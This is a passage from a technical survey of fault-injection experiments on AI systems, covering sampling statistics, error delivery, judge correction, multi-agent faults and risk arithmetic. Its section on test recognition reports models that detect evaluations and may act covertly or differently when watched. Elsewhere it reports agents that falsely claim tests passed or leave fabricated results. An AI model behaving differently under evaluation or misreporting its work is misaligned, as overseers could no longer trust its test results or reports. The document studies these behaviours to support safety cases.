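A correlation of 0.3 is at the low end of what researchers have measured. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times per question on two sets of research and reasoning questions and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774. At 0.774, the assistant's 500 runs would be worth only about 63 independent runs, and the margin would be ±5.9 points. They treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also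 means that repeats add little information. Their paper contains two formulas for the margin that disagree. The appropriate one separates the two sources of variance and gives ±4.0 points for the assistant's runs at a correlation of 0.3. The other divides by the total number of runs as if they were independent and would give ±2.1 points.

Those agents faced no injected faults, so a developer has to estimate r from her own campaign, and she should do so separately for each fault class. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares agent configurations, warns that pooling different tasks inflates the correlation because it counts differences between tasks as differences between configurations. Pooling fault classes would likewise count differences between classes as differences between questions.

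Repeats still help show why the assistant misses a fault. The 30 missed documents could be three questions that it got wrong all ten times, which would suggest a gap in the checker's table, or 30 questions that it got wrong once each. A single run gives little information about which questions the assistant tends to get wrong, because with r at 0.3, only 30% of the variance in single-run scores reflects real differences between questions. For averages over ten runs, the share is 81%.

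### How the error reaches the model

Experimenters can also remove the variation between runs. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) used software that makes a language model give exactly the same output whenever it receives the same input. They could then change only how an error message reaches an agent and attribute any difference in the agent's next action to that change.

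Their first study used 60 scenarios in which an agent called a tool, such as a flight-status lookup, and the call failed. Each scenario had three versions, one for each kind of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one, such as a refusal of access. The researchers either left the error in the tool's reply or deleted the failed call and described the error in a note at the end of the user's message. In half the conversations, they added a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry would probably work. That made 720 conversations for each of the eight models. The results for two of these models show how much performance varied.

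| Model and error | Error in tool's reply | Same, with guidance | Error in note | Same, with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B retries after a temporary error | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B stops after a permanent error | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B retries after a temporary error | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B stops after a permanent error | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

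Moving the error from the tool's reply to the note, while keeping the guidance the same, raised Qwen3-8B's correct retries from 8% to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B retried almost regardless of the error, and an explicit instruction not to call any tool again had no effect. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers put the message in a new user turn after the failed call.

A second study tested that arrangement with 60 new scenarios and 13 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of permanent errors when the error stayed in the tool's reply, 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new turn. For most of the other models, it made little difference whether the note replaced the failed call or followed it. Without the two Llama models that produced most of the gain, the average difference was about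 zero, so there is no general correction for how an error is delivered.

The researchers then built the new-turn arrangement into their software and tested it on longer tasks. It raised success after visible errors on the public benchmark ToolMaze by 14.2 points with smaller models and 10.5 points with larger ones, but made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. All these runs used open models that always chose their most likely next word, so the size of the effect in a commercial model with some randomness is unknown.

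The medication assistant's 499 handled timeouts show only how it responds to timeouts reported in one particular way. If the injection tool returns an error message but the real laboratory service returns nothing, the campaign tested a different fault from the one that occurs on the wards. The fault list should therefore include the exact text of the error and its place in the conversation, and testers should repeat the timeout runs after any update that changes either.

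The study also shows the value of fault-free comparisons. In a small test with a coding agent, the new arrangement seemed to lower the pass rate by 67 percentage points even when no fault was injected. The test folders had Korean characters in their names, and the models often failed to copy them into file paths. After the researchers renamed the folders, the difference shrank to 8 points, which could easily be due to chance with so few tasks.

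### Deciding whether a response was acceptable

An open-ended answer, unlike a stored memory word, rarely has a single correct form. "5 mg once a day" and "2.5 mg twice a day" give the same daily amount, but whether they are equally safe depends on the drug. A difference from the fault-free run does not prove a failure either, since two normal runs can also differ. Software testers call the difficulty of judging whether an output is correct the oracle problem.

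Simple rules are easy to apply but can misjudge a response. In their coding-agent test, Woo and colleagues used keywords to detect whether the agent had told the user that a data service refused access. Without the new arrangement, seven of 12 runs counted as honest reports under this rule. When the researchers read those seven, they found one that claimed the tests had passed, one that only listed possible causes, and two that mentioned the error but left a file of made-up results. Under ToolMaze's rule, a run with a temporary fault can pass only if the model makes two or more calls to the tool that failed, so a product that retries automatically, before the model sees the error, fails even if it works perfectly.

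Many developers use a second language model as the judge. Suppose one had scored the wrong-document runs instead of the pharmacists and had also reported 94%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such a score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true share of good responses, p is the share of all responses the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of good responses it accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad responses it rejects. If the judge accepts 99% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones, the corrected coverage is 0.64/0.69, or 92.8%. That means about 464 of the 500 responses were good, and the judge accepted 459 of them plus 11 of the 36 bad ones, for a total of 470.

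The correction can raise or lower the coverage estimate, because this judge overstates coverage when the true value is below 96.8% and understates it above that. Even for a product that handled every fault, the judge would report about 99%, so its uncorrected results could not confirm the 99.8% for timeouts.

q₀ and q₁ have to be estimated from responses that people have also scored, and those estimates have their own sampling error. Suppose pharmacists score 200 randomly chosen runs and find 14 bad responses. Even if all the runs were independent, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give the corrected coverage a margin of about ±4.4 points, wider than the ±3.6 points from the pharmacists' 200 scores alone. The judge helps only when it scores many more runs. With 5,000, the margin is about ±3.3 points. Lee and colleagues likewise found, in a test on human preferences between chatbot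 answers, that none of seven judges beat an equal number of human scores used directly.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the scored examples and in the campaign. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly. He summarises a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the formula's denominator, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one biology comparison, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

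Fault classes could differ in the same way. A judge might easily spot the wrong form of a drug but overlook an outdated weight. If it recognised only 40% of bad responses after stale records, a reported 94% would mean a true coverage of 87.2%, not 92.8%. The developer therefore needs human scores from every class. When those scores are available, Fiedler's simulations favour another method, PPI++, which starts from the human scores and uses the judge's verdicts only to the extent that they reduce the variance.

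### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that the model behaves the same in tests as on the wards. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

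A model's recognition of a test can distort the result in either direction. The model might be more careful because it is being watched, or less careful because no real patient is involved. If the assistant recognised half of the wrong-document runs as tests and handled 98% of those correctly but only 90% of the others, testers would measure 94%, while the rate on the wards would be 90%. Matched runs do not solve this, because the fault-free run may look like a test too.

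Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) says the evaluator's reason was how often the model mentioned being tested.

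Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognize a test. Li and colleagues note that models that do not reason in writing mention a test in under 1% of cases, yet their behavior does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

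Injected faults add further clues that the model is being tested. A vaccine sheet returned for a question about blood-pressure tablets looks like a trick, while a sheet for another form of the same drug looks like an ordinary mistake. Text that testers insert into the model's own earlier answers may also stand out. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by asking eight models whether somebody tampered with their previous turns. In the medication assistant, the tester corrupts the dose after the model has finished, so the model cannot notice unless it sees the conversation again.

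The developer can reduce the clues by replaying real requests from the wards, with patients' names replaced by plausible ones, and by injecting mistakes that the retriever has made. She can then mix the test records with records from a supervised trial and ask the model to tell them apart. Both sets should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use record accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the record appeared. If the model does well, it could recognise the tests, but that doesn't show that it behaved differently in them.

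The checker is ordinary code and treats the same draft identically in a test and on a ward, so it helps to record which component caught each fault. Suppose the checker caught 420 of the 470 wrong documents that were handled, and the model caught the other 50 by noticing that the sheet didn't match the request. If the model noticed only because it suspected a test, and its drafts were otherwise the same, coverage on the wards could be as low as 420/500, or 84%.

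## What injection experiments on AI systems have found

Researchers have injected faults into AI systems at many levels, from single memory bits to messages between agents. The hardware experiments are close to automotive practice because they measure how many harmful faults a protection stops. Most of the agent experiments measure how many tasks the system still completes, which is much weaker evidence about safety.

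### Bit flips beneath neural networks

A neural network is stored in a computer's memory as millions of numbers, and one flipped bit can change what the network recognises in an image. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built part of a safety case around a range check. Engineers first run the network on ordinary images and record the smallest and largest values in each layer. In use, the check flags any value outside those limits and replaces it, for example with zero.

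The check works because of how computers store these numbers. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the scale, and 23 bits for the digits. The weights (learned numbers) in these networks are close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. A value that large is easy to detect, and more than 99% of the weight flips that changed an answer flipped this bit from 0 to 1.

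The researchers flipped one random bit at a time in three image-recognition networks, either in the weights or in the intermediate results. They made 100,000 injections for each of the six combinations of network and location. Between 1.3% and 2.4% of the flips made the unprotected network misclassify an image it had previously got right. The check flagged at least 98.9% of these harmful flips in every combination. This is measured coverage in the automotive sense, and each coverage figure is based only on the 1,300 to 2,400 harmful flips in that combination.

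With ten bit flips in the weights, the unprotected networks misclassified at least half of the images. Repairing out-of-range values by setting them to zero reduced this to about 1%. The weight tests used only 500 sets of flips, each on 1,000 images, so the half-million classifications are far from independent.

Geissler and colleagues also separated dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, using pictures from traffic cameras. They counted mistaking a pedestrian for background as critical, but not mistaking a car for a pedestrian, because that would only make a vehicle more cautious. In the unprotected network, up to 41% of the mistakes from flips in weights and up to 78% of those from flips in intermediate results were critical. The range check reduced critical and other mistakes about equally.

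Some flips produce results that are not usable numbers, such as infinity. Geissler and colleagues assume that these do not endanger anyone, because the computer can repeat the calculation or a backup can take over. With ten flips in the weights, this happened for 22% of images in one protected network and 26% in another, so the safety case needs a working backup. The experiment supports the claim that range checks catch almost all harmful single flips in these networks and this number format. It does not establish how often flips occur, which the safety case treats as a constant, and it excludes images that the network misreads without any fault.

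In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) protected the hardware instead. Their accelerator, the part of a satellite's chip that runs neural networks, has 16 computing units split into two halves. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same calculation one clock cycle apart, and the hardware repeats the work if the results differ. A majority vote among three copies of the controller determines each step, and error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory.

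For each scenario, the team drew 100,000 faults at random from all combinations of circuit element and moment, and injected them into a detailed simulation of the circuit. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults caused a wrong result. Redundancy mode reduced this to 0.20% to 0.25%, a drop of about 96%. The hardware corrected every error it detected, and the remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting and error-correcting circuits.

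Harmless faults could make even the unprotected design look good, because at least 92.4% of injections into it caused no wrong result. If an engineer put the raw counts into ISO's single-point fault metric, the design would meet the 90% target for ASIL B.

The 96% also slightly overstates the improvement, for the reason Schirmeier and colleagues gave about protected software. The protected accelerator is 15% larger than the original and takes 70% to 90% longer in redundancy mode, so each calculation exposes more circuitry to radiation for longer. If the number of hits is proportional to area and time, the number of wrong results per calculation falls by about 93%.

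In a separate test of 100,000 bit flips in an unprotected controller, most visible failures were wrong results and few were crashes. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop early, so the accelerator would return an incomplete calculation on time. A watchdog timer, which detects a stalled chip, would miss this error.

Tedeschi and colleagues did not weight their faults by how often each occurs in practice, but they cite rates that could be used to do so. Radiation flips about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all bits per day in low orbit, and an extreme solar event can raise the rate to 10⁻² in a much higher orbit.

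*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a similar campaign on the models that language-model agents run on. The tester flips two bits in one weight and leaves them flipped, so the agent uses the damaged model at every step of its task. The campaign has 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 fault-free runs of each task for comparison.

### Errors inside agent teams

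An agent team divides a task among several agents with different roles, such as programmer and tester. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one member of each team unreliable. One of their methods rewrites the agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes. The other intercepts the agent's messages and, by default, puts errors in 20% of the lines in each. They tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

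Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a senior agent typically compares several answers. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so anyone quoting the result in a safety case should state which average they are using.

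Obvious errors sometimes did less damage than subtle ones. When the researchers put errors in 60% of the lines in a message instead of 40%, three of the six systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one programming task, an injected bug led the agents to notice a real bug next to it, and they fixed both. Testing mostly with obvious errors will therefore make a team of agents look more reliable than it is.

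Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector, an extra agent that checks and corrects all messages. In a three-agent programming team, these two protections together recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to the agent with rewritten instructions. Of 164 test problems, the team solved about 125 without faults, 71 with that agent and 123 once the protections were added, a net recovery of 52 of the 54 lost problems. Even if these were 54 independent trials with two misses, they would be too few to show 90% coverage, which would take 61 trials with that many misses. The 96.4% also measures recovered performance, not errors caught, since a team can solve a problem despite an unnoticed error.

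Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected a wider range of faults, 15 types in seven groups.

| Group | What the testers inject |
| --- | --- |
| Planning | A plan that cannot work, or one with essential information missing |
| Memory | Lost conversation history, or a history compressed too far |
| Reasoning | A plausible false statement |
| Action | The wrong tool, a wrong value for a tool, or a badly formatted request |
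| Configuration | A muddled role, or an order to trust another agent blindly |
| Instruction | A contradictory or vague request from the user |
| Communication | Messages that loop back, multiply or go to the wrong agents |

The experiments tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT is a chain of agents that writes programs, and Camel is a pair of agents that shop on a simulated website. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends wrong answers back for revision. The score is the share of tasks solved in a normal run that the system still solves when a fault is injected.

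That score is biased downwards because the researchers ran each task only once per condition. Suppose a system solves each task on 80% of attempts. Of the tasks it solved in the first run, it would solve only 80% in a second run, so it would score 80% even without injected faults. Repeated fault-free runs, as in the campaign with damaged weights, would show the size of this bias.

When given unworkable plans, MetaGPT scored 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic scored over 89% with both. Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's scores to its cycle of criticism and revision. MetaGPT scored over 93% when messages were looped, duplicated or misdirected. These faults hardly affected it because ordinary code filters out such messages before an agent reads them.

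When given contradictory or vague requests, MetaGPT scored at most 13.7% and Table-Critic scored between 17% and 41%. These scores are poor evidence of danger because asking the user what a contradictory request means can be the safest response, but a benchmark that requires a finished answer will normally count it as a failure.

### Whether a second look helps

Jia and colleagues also tested what happens when Table-Critic's judge, a kind of safety mechanism, is faulty. They instructed the judge to accept all answers without checking, then put errors into the answers. Car engineers use the same kind of double injection to find latent faults. Table-Critic scored 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, which followed the corrupted instruction more strictly.

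Jia and colleagues recommend that agents question instructions that seem wrong. For a safety case, protecting the judge's instructions from alteration would be simpler, because it is hard to make claims about a judge that may ignore its instructions.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, reports that self-reflection made agents worse at recovering from faults. The study compared ReAct, a design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, with Reflexion, which adds a step of reflection after failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that self-reflection may amplify the effects of faults, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight. The counts also include only explicit errors, such as timeouts, after which an agent often just needs to try again, so reflection adds little.

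The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huang's inspector and Table-Critic's judge check other agents' work for errors, and they helped as long as their own instructions were intact. Gupta's agents reviewed their own work, and the sample is too small to show that doing so was harmful.

### Failing tools and damaged replies

Gupta's benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and 1,280 runs. Ordinary code checks the final state of each simulated database, so the scores do not depend on a language model's judgement. Gupta compared fault types using 80 runs for each. Agents completed 79 with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly. He ranks rate limits as the most damaging fault, but agents completed only two fewer runs with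 them than with the mixture. That difference is also too small to support his speculation that a mixture may help agents adapt.

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a much clearer difference. Its testers gave five agent configurations ten tests with each of 12 fault types. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. Unlike plausible bad data, an error message shows the agent that something is wrong, although Woo and colleagues found that the message's placement can change what the agent does next.

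*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) makes the same distinction between faults that an agent can read and faults that it must infer. It also shows that an injected fault may never take effect. Two of its fault types, a missing tool and a changed data format, apply to one particular tool and have no effect unless the agent calls it. The researchers chose a tool that the correct solution uses, but these faults still took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. Counting the other trials as successes would have inflated the results.

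AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), damages the replies that agents receive from the language model. Its 65 settings include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled text and wrong formats. Depending on the setting, it damages one reply or every reply. The researchers tested five agent systems with four models. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of programming problems that four of the systems solved on the first attempt.

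| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |

MapCoder, in which agents work in a fixed sequence, loses far more than the other systems whichever model it uses. The ranking of the other systems varies by model, although the project's website describes the full ranking as identical for all four models. In the table, MAD is the second most affected system with Claude and the least affected with GPT-5.2, while EvoMAC is the least affected with Claude and the second most affected with the other three models.

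These averages give every setting the same weight. If the developers added ten more ways to cut a reply short, the averages would change even if the agents stayed the same.

### Lost messages and team structure

The largest of these studies, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested faults in messages between agents. It covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, with three team structures and three model configurations. The researchers dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered messages at three points: when one agent asks another to act, when a result comes back, and when an agent hands its evidence to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. They compared the original message with the delivered one to confirm that each fault had taken effect. Faults took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

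In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks despite the faults, while chains completed 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%. Huang and colleagues had found hierarchies the most resilient and recommended them. The results differ partly because Huang's faulty agents sent wrong content, while many of Zhou's faults removed content that a later agent needed.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the flat teams' advantage came almost entirely from the handover of evidence. When that message went missing, their success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other structures. At the two earlier stages, the difference was below 0.7 percentage points. The flat teams could get the missing evidence by another route, and the senior agent in Huang's hierarchies could compare several versions of an answer. This suggests that the resilient teams in both studies had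 a second source of information in common, so a safety case should describe that source and not rely on a word like "hierarchical".

Jia and colleagues' finding that communication faults are the least destructive is also consistent with Zhou and colleagues' failure rate. Jia and colleagues changed how often messages arrived and who received them, but not their content, and they tested these faults only in MetaGPT, which has filters for such problems. A safety case that cites "resilience to communication faults" therefore has to specify which faults it covers.

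Zhou and colleagues also found that switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. AgentChaos also suggests that structure matters more than the model, at least for MapCoder. But Jia and colleagues found cases where the model mattered a great deal. When they inserted false statements into MetaGPT's work, it scored 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

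In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues compared protecting task execution with protecting the evidence that agents exchange. Each kind of protection prevented failures in some runs where the other did not. Evidence protection failed when the same fault reached every available copy, much as an error in a shared pharmacy database would get past the medication assistant's checker.

### Failures without a warning

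Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Among failures where part of a message had gone missing, 76.2% were silent. A message can lose a crucial condition and still look complete, so the next agent carries on.

The 20.7% applies to the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, about two-thirds of the total. The share across all failures could be anywhere from 14% to 48%, depending on what happened in the rest. The share also depends on the mix of injected faults. A campaign with more missing text and fewer lost messages would produce more silent failures in the same teams.

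Silent faults are also hard to identify afterwards. Of the basic faults in AgentChaos, cutting replies short caused the largest fall in performance, but automatic diagnosis identified this fault correctly only 4.3% of the time. Across all faults, diagnosis by a set of rules was correct in about 52% of cases, and diagnosis by a language model in about 47%.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark for diagnosing faults. It has 275 logs from five agent systems, covering ten fault types and some fault-free runs. The researchers removed every trace of the injection tool, then asked language models to name the fault and locate it. Accuracy was low on both tasks, though a matching reference log helped with some faults.

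Diagnosing a fault and protecting against its effects are separate abilities. The medication assistant's checker can stop a dangerous dose without identifying its cause, and identifying the cause afterwards does not help a patient who has already received the dose. However, poor diagnosis can distort later safety work. A developer who uses incident logs to choose which faults to inject will underestimate how common cut-off replies are if most of them are logged under other causes.

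### Completing a task and preventing harm

Suppose testers give the wrong document to two versions of the medication assistant, 100 times each. The eager version shows the right dose 80 times and a wrong dose without a warning 20 times. The cautious version shows the right dose 50 times, a warning 48 times and a wrong dose without a warning twice. A benchmark that measures completed tasks would score the eager version at 80% and the cautious one at 50%. Measured coverage, which also counts warnings as successes, is 80% for the eager version and 98% for the cautious one. The eager version would endanger ten times as many patients.

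An agent can also do damage while completing its task. In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, which costs $300. It passes if Bob has a confirmed booking on that flight, even if it first booked the $500 flight by mistake and never cancelled it. Timeouts create a similar risk in real services. A service may carry out an order but fail to confirm it, so an agent that tries again completes its task but places the order twice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* excludes half-finished changes by design, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves this hazard untested.

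"Recovery" has several meanings. Jia and colleagues report that the systems fixed every bad tool request they reacted to, yet in some settings they completed only a little over 61% of those tasks. The researchers also count a protective reaction in every run where an agent received the order to trust blindly, although two of the three systems then solved no tasks. Neither of these 100% rates could replace measured coverage in a safety case.

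| Study | Main outcome | Does it test a protection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geissler and colleagues | Wrong classifications, with critical ones counted separately | Yes, the range check |
| Tedeschi and colleagues | Wrong results from the accelerator | Yes, redundancy and error correction |
| Huang and colleagues | Task performance | Partly, by adding challenges and an inspector |
| Jia and colleagues | Tasks still solved, and reactions to faults | Partly, through built-in judges and filters |
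| Gupta | Tasks completed, and recovery from explicit errors | No |
| AgentChaos | Tasks solved, and diagnosis | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tasks completed, and silent failures | Partly, in the comparison of two protections |
| *When Agentic Executions Fail* | Diagnosis | No |

Only Geissler and colleagues sort wrong outcomes by how dangerous they are. The agent studies marked "partly" show that a protection raises the number of completed tasks. To use such a study as evidence about safety, researchers would have to separate the failed runs that stopped or warned the user from those that delivered a wrong result, and check the completed runs for harmful side effects. The campaign with damaged weights begins to look for effects beyond task success by including AgentDojo, a set of security-sensitive tasks.

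Few of these experiments choose faults by how often they occur. Geissler's and Tedeschi's teams drew faults evenly from the bits or circuit elements they had selected. Gupta's medium setting assigns 25% of faults to timeouts, 25% to rate limits, 20% to incomplete replies and 15% each to changed formats and stale data, with no data to support these shares.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) is the exception. The researchers matched their mix of injected faults to incidents collected from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. They also distinguish permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. They warn that public bug reports are a biased sample and that the mix should serve as "a stress test rather than a certification instrument". In a safety case, bug reports can suggest that one fault is twice as common as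 another, but they cannot show how often either occurs without a count of successful tool calls.

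## Turning coverage into an estimate of risk

Coverage describes what happens once a fault is present. Risk also depends on how often faults occur and how much harm follows when one gets through. A product with 99% coverage and 10,000 dangerous faults a year lets 100 of them through, while a product with 90% coverage and 50 faults a year lets through five.

### Adding up the faults that get through

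Let λᵢ be the rate of dangerous faults in class i, and cᵢ the coverage of that class. The expected number of faults that get through is

N = Σ λᵢ · (1 − cᵢ) + λ(U)

where λ(U) is the rate of dangerous faults missing from the fault list. Nobody has injected those, so the formula cautiously assumes that all of them get through. ISO's hourly metric for hardware is a sum of the same kind.

The rates and the coverage must refer to the same set of faults. The medication assistant's campaign left out harmless runs, so λᵢ should include only faults that would lead to a wrong dose if nothing intervened. If the retriever fetches a wrong sheet 1,000 times per million questions, but the dose is still right in 600 of those cases, the rate is 400 per million. The rates below, like the injection results, are invented.

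| Fault class | Dangerous faults per million questions | Coverage | Faults that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong document | 400 | 94.0% | 24.0 |
| Stale patient record | 80 | 86.0% | 11.2 |
| Tool timeout | 900 | 99.8% | 1.8 |
| Corrupted output | 20 | 98.0% | 0.4 |
| All listed faults | 1,400 | 97.33% | 37.4 |
| Unlisted faults | 50 | 0% (assumed) | 50.0 |
| All faults | 1,450 | 93.97% | 87.4 |

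Weighted coverage of the listed faults is 97.33%, higher than the 94.45% the testers got by pooling their runs, because the easily handled timeouts make up 64% of real faults. Neither percentage measures risk. If every fault rate doubled, weighted coverage would still be 97.33%, but wrong doses would double to 74.8 per million.

The unlisted faults are only 3.4% of all faults but 57% of those that get through. If the checker catches none of them, the total can't fall below 50, however well the assistant handles the listed faults. Zero coverage is probably too pessimistic, since the checker reacts to the dose, not its cause. If it caught half of the unlisted faults, the total would be 62.4. To claim that figure, the developer would need evidence about the doses that unlisted faults produce.

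Errors in the assumed fault rates can easily matter more here than sampling error. Even if all 500 runs in each class were independent, the estimate that 37.4 listed faults get through would have a 95% margin of ±9.4. But if wrong documents are twice as common as the developer thinks, the number rises to 61.4, although weighted coverage falls by less than a percentage point, to 96.6%.

To estimate harm, the developer multiplies each term by the average harm per wrong dose. Suppose 5% of the wrong doses caused by wrong documents injure a patient, and 25% of those caused by stale records do. Wrong documents would then cause 1.2 injuries per million questions and stale records 2.8, so stale records would do more harm even though they cause fewer wrong doses. Fault injection can't measure these percentages, which depend on the drugs, the patients and whether nurses notice the error.

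Kläs and colleagues do a similar calculation for their stop-sign detector, which has a failure limit of 0.2%. They estimate that 0.05% of inputs come from outside the intended area of use, such as when the car has crossed a border, and count all of them as failures. That leaves about 0.15% for failures within the area. A monitor that catches at least 30% of those failures raises the allowance to 0.21%, and a GPS check for border crossings raises it to 0.25%. They also recommend more general detectors of unfamiliar input, but think it questionable to include them in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar input to test them on. The same reasoning supports assuming zero coverage for unlisted faults.

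### When two mechanisms miss the same faults

A developer who wants fewer misses will often add a second safety mechanism. If each mechanism misses 5% of faults, it is tempting to multiply and claim that both miss only 0.25%. That is correct only if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same cases, both miss 5%, and the second mechanism adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

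P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The table applies the formula to two mechanisms that each miss 5% of the 400 wrong documents.

| Correlation | Both miss | Wrong doses per million questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 6.7 |
| 1 | 5.00% | 20.0 |

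Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint misses.

Chip designers call this problem common-cause failure. *SafeLS* (2023) describes a processor with two cores that check each other. It explains that identical cores in the same electrical state may make the same error, which comparing them would not reveal. Designers avoid this by using different cores or by running one slightly behind the other.

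Failures in AI products can share a cause in more ways. Besides relying on a shared pharmacy database, the assistant could use drafting and reviewing models trained on the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models that have the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item.

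Using a different kind of model doesn't reliably make errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may reflect different rating conventions between the models and the human raters, but an assessor couldn't assume independence given this evidence.

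Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a second model's accuracy matters more than its family. That holds when errors are common, because many joint errors then happen by chance. But for two mechanisms that each miss only 5% of cases, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses by about a quarter.

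A weak mechanism that fails for reasons unrelated to the checker's can therefore be more useful than a strong one that fails for the same reasons as the checker. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument for safety techniques in general. If the checker misses 5% of faults, adding an independent mechanism that misses 20% leaves 1% undetected. Adding one that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the checker's, leaves 1.68%.

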